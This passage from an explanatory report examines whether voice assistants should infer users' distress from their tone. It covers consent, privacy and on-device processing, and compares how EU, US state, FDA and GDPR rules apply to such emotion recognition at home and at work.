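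Supporters can reply that a voice signal doesn't have to measure emotion accurately to help an assistant decide which users to ask about distress. That's a good answer if the assistant does nothing more than ask, and if tests show that the signal identifies distressed users more often than chance would. It doesn't justify a stronger response, or a product that claims its signal is useful without testing it.

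The objection about surveillance applies even if the software is accurate. The assistant has to analyse the voices of 999 other users to find the 1 in 1,000 who is distressed. A company that can tell when people feel low could show them advertisements at those moments or make the assistant more affectionate to keep lonely users talking. An employer or an insurer might want the same information. Better accuracy would make these uses more effective.

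A company can promise to use the readings only for support and delete them at once, but users can't check that it does, so they need someone outside the company to do it. Zoha Khawaja, a health researcher at Simon Fraser University who studied voice-based mental health apps for her thesis, argues for oversight. *Pressing need for ethical and regulatory oversight of therapeutic voice AI* (Stubbs, 2025) reports that Khawaja sees potential in these apps but urges caution as they move towards clinical use.

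Others would use the voice only together with words and context. The study of German workers' voice messages said that the voice would be neither the only indicator of stress nor the best one. Chiba and colleagues combined these sources by adding written notes about callers' voices to the transcripts of crisis calls.

The strongest point in its favour is how well software can detect suicidal thoughts from words. In a separate test, the language model that checked Sona's transcripts flagged all 58 conversations in which experts had found active suicidal thoughts, and only 2 of the 309 in which they had found no warning signs. The test left out ambiguous conversations, so the model would make more mistakes in practice, but no voice classifier has come close to these figures on new speakers.

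This approach also has a weakness. The voice adds little when a user talks openly about suicide, and there are few words to combine it with when a user says only "No, I'm fine". Tone is most likely to change the assistant's decision when the words are ambiguous, for example when someone mentions a funeral and then changes the subject. In the last two cases, the sensible next step is to ask the user, because the answer supplies the missing words. The two-step design is therefore a practical way to follow this third position. It also meets much of the first objection, but it doesn't address surveillance, which depends on what happens to the recordings and scores.

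### Consent and control

Telling users about a safety feature does not always prepare them for it. Before the questionnaire, the Sona app told users that a member of the care team might phone them. Glasner and colleagues later interviewed seven people who had triggered an alert. The call surprised several of them, including some who remembered the notice. The interviewees generally appreciated the call, but one was uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had called "out of the blue". Another suggested a plain warning that someone might call, shown at sign-up on a page separate from the terms of service.

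At a minimum, users should know that the assistant analyses how they sound, what it may do as a result and who else could find out. Agreeing to be asked a check-in question shouldn't count as agreeing to have someone else alerted. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is a reasonable model for alerts, because the user chooses the contact in advance and gets a warning before anyone else reads the conversation.

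Consent is harder to get with a shared speaker, because the person who set it up may have agreed to voice analysis, but a visiting friend or a child has not. The assistant could analyse only the voices of people who have signed up, but it would have to store information about their voices to recognise them.

Processing recordings on the device protects them better than a promise to delete them from a company's servers. An assistant could analyse the audio and then delete it, as the phones in the German read-aloud study did. It could then ask its question if the score is high enough, and delete the score too. If it compared users with their usual voices, it would have to keep some measurements, but those could also stay on the device.

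A company without recordings couldn't easily find out whether its software kept misjudging people with Parkinson's disease, though it could ask volunteers to donate recordings and report how they felt. Many assistants send speech to a data centre because their language models are too large for a phone. Separating the distress score from the rest of the system doesn't protect privacy much if the company keeps the recording anyway. An alert or a human review can't happen entirely on the device, since someone else has to receive the information.

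Users should be able to switch the feature off without losing the rest of the assistant. A spoken request such as "stop asking me that" should be enough, and the assistant shouldn't treat it as a sign of distress or report it to anyone. Some people who need help will turn the feature off, but users who can't may hide more of their distress. Glasner and colleagues suspect that some participants played down their suicidal thoughts because they knew an honest answer could lead to a phone call. A user with the same worry can learn to sound cheerful around the speaker, or unplug it.

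## What does the law allow and require?

European law restricts software that infers emotion from the voice and bans most uses of it in workplaces and schools. A growing number of US states require companies to respond when chatbot users express suicidal thoughts. A company can comply with both the European and American laws by responding to what users say and ignoring their tone, because none of the American laws described here requires it to detect distress from the voice.

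### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Measurements of pitch and loudness fit that description, so a classifier that uses them to label a flat "No, I'm fine" as sad would count as an emotion recognition system. Because the definition includes intentions, it would also cover software that inferred from the sound of someone's voice that they were planning suicide.

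Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. The definition also leaves out software that only notices an obvious feature of speech, such as whispering. A smart speaker that whispers back to a whispering user is not an emotion recognition system, but it becomes one if it treats the whisper as a sign of fear. A developer can't avoid the rules by calling a voice "flatter than usual" if the assistant uses the flatness to infer distress.

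Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. But Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) lists software that infers emotions from the way a person types among the banned examples. Keystroke rhythm is biometric data, unlike the content of an email.

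If an assistant converts speech to text and a language model judges only the transcript, the judgement is probably not based on biometric data, as with the email, because it depends only on the user's words. But if a separate classifier adds a note that the user sounds sad, as in the workaround for text-based assistants, that note comes from biometric data. Audio language models are harder to classify because they process words and tone together. Such a model might give a gentler answer to a shaky voice without producing an emotion label, and it is unclear whether a regulator would count that as inferring emotion.

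The Act's rules on emotion recognition leave out the analysis of words, which predicted students' feelings better than prosody did in the Texas study. Data protection law still applies to the transcript.

### The ban, its exceptions and the dates

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that "workplace" includes shops, cars and temporary sites. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban binds employers as well as software makers and applies from recruitment to dismissal. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

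A call centre may analyse whether its customers sound angry, but it may not track its employees' emotions. Since both voices are on the call, the software has to separate them reliably.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the medical exception narrowly, limiting it to uses such as therapy with an approved medical device. They exclude general monitoring of stress at work and list software for detecting burnout or depression among employees as an example of what remains banned. An employer therefore can't justify monitoring all its employees' voices by saying that it wants to look after them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret the exception differently.

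Outside work and education, the EU AI Act permits emotion recognition but lists it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the amendment to 24 July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates.

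| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and educational institutions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to inform falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. It has an exception for lawful use in detecting crimes, according to *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, a page by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. No exception would apply to an ordinary voice assistant.

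### Why the EU restricts it

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban, one of which is doubt about the science. It notes that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. It then lists three weaknesses of emotion recognition: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria when they reviewed research on faces.

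The other reason is the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse to let an employer's software analyse their voice, and a wrong reading could affect whether they are promoted or dismissed.

Doubts about accuracy alone can't explain why the ban covers employees but not customers, since the same classifier makes the same mistakes about both people on a call. The main differences are how freely each person can leave and how much a mistake could harm them. More accurate software wouldn't remove those differences.

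### What American chatbot laws require

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU ban. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. Most of the recent state laws on chatbots deal instead with what happens when a user mentions suicide.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. A product can fall under this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

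SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

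"Expresses" covers spoken words as well as typed ones, but it is hard to apply to tone alone. A sob can express misery, but a listener can't tell from it that the person is thinking of suicide. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but doesn't define them. The crisis-line studies show little about tone on its own, so a company could more easily defend a method that uses the user's words.

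SB 243 exempts many smart speakers. A stand-alone voice-controlled speaker is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces replies likely to elicit an emotional response. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, and according to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes. A distress detector could bring a speaker back under the law, because a device that remembers how a user sounded last week and gently asks about their mood does both things an exempt speaker must not do.

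New York's law took effect two months before California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service. Mitrani reports in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

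Unlike SB 243, the New York law mentions "voice emotion AI", but only in describing the technologies a companion may use, and it doesn't require companies to use them. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that New York doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, so the duty's limits are uncertain. One could argue that a company that already measures tone should consider it as part of its reasonable efforts, but that wouldn't oblige other companies to start measuring it.

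Other states have followed, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by the middle of 2026, all of which require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the laws exempt virtual assistants. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's on 1 July 2027, according to a table by WashU Law, an American law school.

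A stalled California bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), would have gone further. It would have required operators to monitor conversations for crisis expressions and, after a second one within 72 hours, suspend the chatbot until a person had reviewed the case. Even this bill defines a crisis expression as a "statement", which the software would have to interpret in context. The bill's author cancelled three committee hearings in June.

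### Stricter rules for children

Two laws from the autumn of 2026 affect what an assistant may do when a teenager sounds upset, and they pull in different directions.

California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September, adds to SB 243 for users under 18, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator doesn't have to alert a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. The law lets the operator choose how to detect risk, but an alarm that is right less than 1% of the time could hardly establish a credible and imminent risk by itself.

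Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device designed for that purpose. A chatbot that told a 15-year-old "You sound depressed" could break this rule.

New York's new law restricts check-in questions to minors. *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans a dozen features for minors, including unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user has asked. The governor signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a teenager asks for a weather forecast in a flat voice, replying "You sound sad, is something wrong?" looks like a violation. "How has your day been?" is less clearly about emotions. The company could also argue that the teenager's tone was part of the request, but no court has considered this yet.

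Another of the twelve bans could prevent an assistant from learning how a teenager usually sounds. It prohibits using information about a user's health or well-being from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. This plainly includes a note that the user sounded miserable yesterday, but may not include a record of average pitch. Read literally, the ban could also affect alerts that depend on an account's history, as the Youth AI Safety Institute believes OpenAI's parental alerts do. Adam's Law, by contrast, lets a chatbot keep information that is necessary for a child's safety.

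The New York law leaves the state's existing duty in place, so a chatbot must still respond to a teenager who talks about suicide. Together, the two laws allow a chatbot to respond when a teenager discloses something like this, but make it risky for the chatbot to encourage the disclosure.

### When a distress detector becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA judges intent largely from what the maker claims about the product. The same voice classifier can therefore be a medical device in one app and not in another.

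The agency doesn't enforce device rules against low-risk "general wellness" products, including relaxation and stress-management aids that make no claim about a disease. It also doesn't enforce them against some software that helps patients with a diagnosed psychiatric condition practise coping skills. These policies would probably give the following results for four invented claims.

| What the company claims | Probable status |
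|---|---|
| "Asks how you are when you sound different" | General wellness product |
| "Helps people with diagnosed anxiety practise coping skills" | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| "Detects signs of depression in your voice" | Medical device |
| "Warns of suicide risk" | Medical device |

A "not for medical use" disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device if its advertising promises to detect depression. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The main example was a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, a much more ambitious product than an assistant that asks a question.

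The maker's intended purpose also matters under EU law, and it can include predicting or monitoring a disease. Kintsugi closed without obtaining authorisation, which shows why a company might prefer to advertise a "check-in". The vaguer claim avoids an expensive review, but then no regulator checks how often the software is wrong.

### Voice recordings and health inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data. It gives biometric data extra protection only when a company uses them to identify someone. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require that use, so a tone classifier can process data that count as biometric under the AI Act without triggering the GDPR's extra protection. That protection does apply when a shared speaker recognises which member of a household is talking.

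The result of the analysis may be more sensitive than the recording. Information about someone's mental health is health data, which has special protection in the EU, and the EU's top court has held that this protection covers sensitive facts that a company could infer indirectly. A "depression risk" score would almost certainly count as health data, even when it is wrong, while a "mildly annoyed" label probably would not. "Distress" lies between them, but a company that plans to offer a helpline when it detects distress would struggle to argue that the label is unrelated to health.

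A company usually needs a user's explicit consent to process their health data. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. The exception might cover passing on the location of a user who has collapsed, but it wouldn't justify analysing a million users' voices in case one of them is in danger.

EU lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they separated these changes from the AI Act amendments and were still negotiating them after those amendments took effect.

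In the United States, legal protection depends on the state and on who holds the data. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most health care providers and companies that work for them, so it usually doesn't apply to an ordinary voice assistant. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers mental health information that a consumer company infers from other data. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, but a distress score that can't identify anyone may not count as a voiceprint.

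### One assistant at home and at work

Suppose a 40-year-old woman asks a general voice assistant for the weather and then says "No, I'm fine" in a flat voice. The assistant analyses her tone and asks how her day has been.

If she is at home in the EU, the ban doesn't apply. The company must tell her that it uses emotion recognition, and it needs her explicit consent if the score counts as health data. A friend who talks to the same speaker has the same rights. From December 2027, the company must also meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, and scoring an individual's distress is probably profiling.

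In California, the company may ask its question. If the product counts as a companion chatbot, the company must refer her to a crisis service when she says she is thinking of suicide, but not when her voice merely sounds flat. In New York, the new children's law will affect her even though she is an adult. It covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation, and it lets a company offer the restricted features only to users whose age it has checked. Her saying she is 40 won't be enough. From January 2027, a company that doesn't want to check ages may have to stop asking anyone in the state unprompted questions about their feelings.

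Analysing a user's tone also creates a record. If the user later died by suicide, the family's lawyers could present a high distress score as a warning that the company ignored. A company that never measured tone would have no score to explain, which gives cautious companies a reason not to build the feature.

If her employer supplies the assistant on a work laptop in the EU, the tone analysis becomes illegal unless it meets the narrow medical or safety exception. The ban applies to the inference itself, so the analysis is illegal even if the assistant responds with a kind question. Keeping the score from her manager may not help either. Her consent would be weak protection, since European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. The employer could switch off the tone analysis and still let the assistant respond if she says that she wants to die.

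In the United States, a voice assistant provided by an employer may face fewer legal duties than one used at home. SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for operations or productivity, Adam's Law excludes chatbots that employers provide only to their staff, and New York exempts systems for internal business purposes. An employee who mentions suicide to such an assistant may therefore have no right to a referral under these laws. Federal disability law generally requires medical examinations of employees to be job-related and necessary for the business. Using software to screen an employee's voice for depression could count as an examination, but asking about her day probably would not.
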